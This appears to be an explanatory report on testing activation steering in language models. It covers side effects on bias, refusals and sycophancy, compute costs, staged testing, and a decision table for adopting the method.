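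Averaged over methods, entanglement was below 2% for reasoning. It was highest for social behaviour (such as agreeing too readily with users) and for moral and political judgements, where it was about 5% on two models and over 10% on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers left and Llama's right. When it succeeded, it otherwise tended to have few side effects, although one version also weakened Llama's refusals and made the model more biased.

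One precaution that takes little compute is to discard any steering setting that changes the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary prompts. In the study that used this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination worked better without it, but entanglement (unintended changes in other behaviors) often more than doubled.

#### Steering during fine-tuning

Reasoning and knowledge scores can also stay flat while a model's safety behaviour changes a great deal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that encourages hallucination. They added a "hallucination" vector to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the unwanted trait during training so that the weights learn less of it.

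At the highest strength, all three models still had hallucination rates of 70% or more, down by no more than about 30 points. The models' rate of compliance with harmful requests on one safety benchmark fell by 39 to 85 points. MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points as the strength changed.

In this case, the side effect made the models safer. But the fine-tuning data seems to have already weakened their refusals, so the vector may mostly have undone that damage. A vector against sycophancy had smaller effects, which were good on some safety benchmarks and bad on others. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and gave no confidence intervals, so the smaller changes could be noise. The large changes are hard to dismiss, and checking only MMLU would have missed them.

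### What the test costs

Computing costs are modest for models of this size. Goyal and Daumé used 15 hours on an older graphics card to train and evaluate each combination of model and method, so their 20 combinations would take about 300 hours. A test with four targets of 2,000 questions needs 64,000 short answers if it covers the unchanged model, the steered model, a good prompt and five random vectors. The abstention control can reuse the unchanged model's answers. Sorting the questions by knowledge and checking for side effects add to the computing, and people's time for checking the grader may well cost more than the computing.

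Testing in stages saves some of this. Testers can first compare the unchanged and steered models on the target most likely to improve, and stop if the whole interval lies below the smallest useful gain. They shouldn't stop early because a result looks good, since repeated checking makes a lucky result more likely. A very small first run won't rule out much. With 500 questions and the same rate of changed answers as before, the interval extends about 2.4 points each way, so the run could rule out a 1-point gain only if the measured effect were below −1.4 points.

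The International Network does not say which steps evaluators should put first when money is short. For deciding whether to adopt a method, the most informative steps would probably be testing written answers on two dissimilar target benchmarks and comparing the method with a good prompt, because either could settle the decision before the more expensive checks.

### Whether to adopt the method

The pattern of results across the targets then points to a decision:

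| Result on the targets | Likely meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Useful gain in written answers on all | The method helps with factual questions beyond its source | Adopt, if side effects are acceptable and no simpler control does as well |
| Useful gain in written answers on some | The gain depends on something those targets share, such as a format or cause of error | Adopt only for similar questions, after a test on the company's own |
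| Gains only in multiple choice | Preferences changed, but written answers did not improve | Reject for a chatbot; consider for ranking candidate answers |
| No target has a useful gain, and the intervals rule one out | The gain is confined to the source or to questions very like it | Reject for general use |
| Intervals too wide to tell | The test was too small | Test more questions, or keep the unchanged model |

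An organisation may not need transfer. A health service whose chatbot answers questions about common medical myths could benefit from a method that helps with misconceptions but not with trivia. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 6 October, supports this view by setting out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

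The objection is fair, but the health service still needs to test for transfer. TruthfulQA is not a sample of the questions that patients ask, so the service should test the method on questions from its own users. Some should be about popular beliefs that are true, in case the vector mainly makes the model more likely to answer "no".

Patients will also ask about doses and opening hours, so the method must at least not make answers to ordinary factual questions less accurate. One option is to steer only when a question resembles a myth. Siu and colleagues found that this kind of conditional steering usually gave a better balance between benefits and side effects. When they used it against bias, however, it often switched on for the wrong prompts because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary ones. A question about a health myth can also look much like any other health question,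 so the service would need to test whether steering switches on for the right questions, as well as testing the vector itself.
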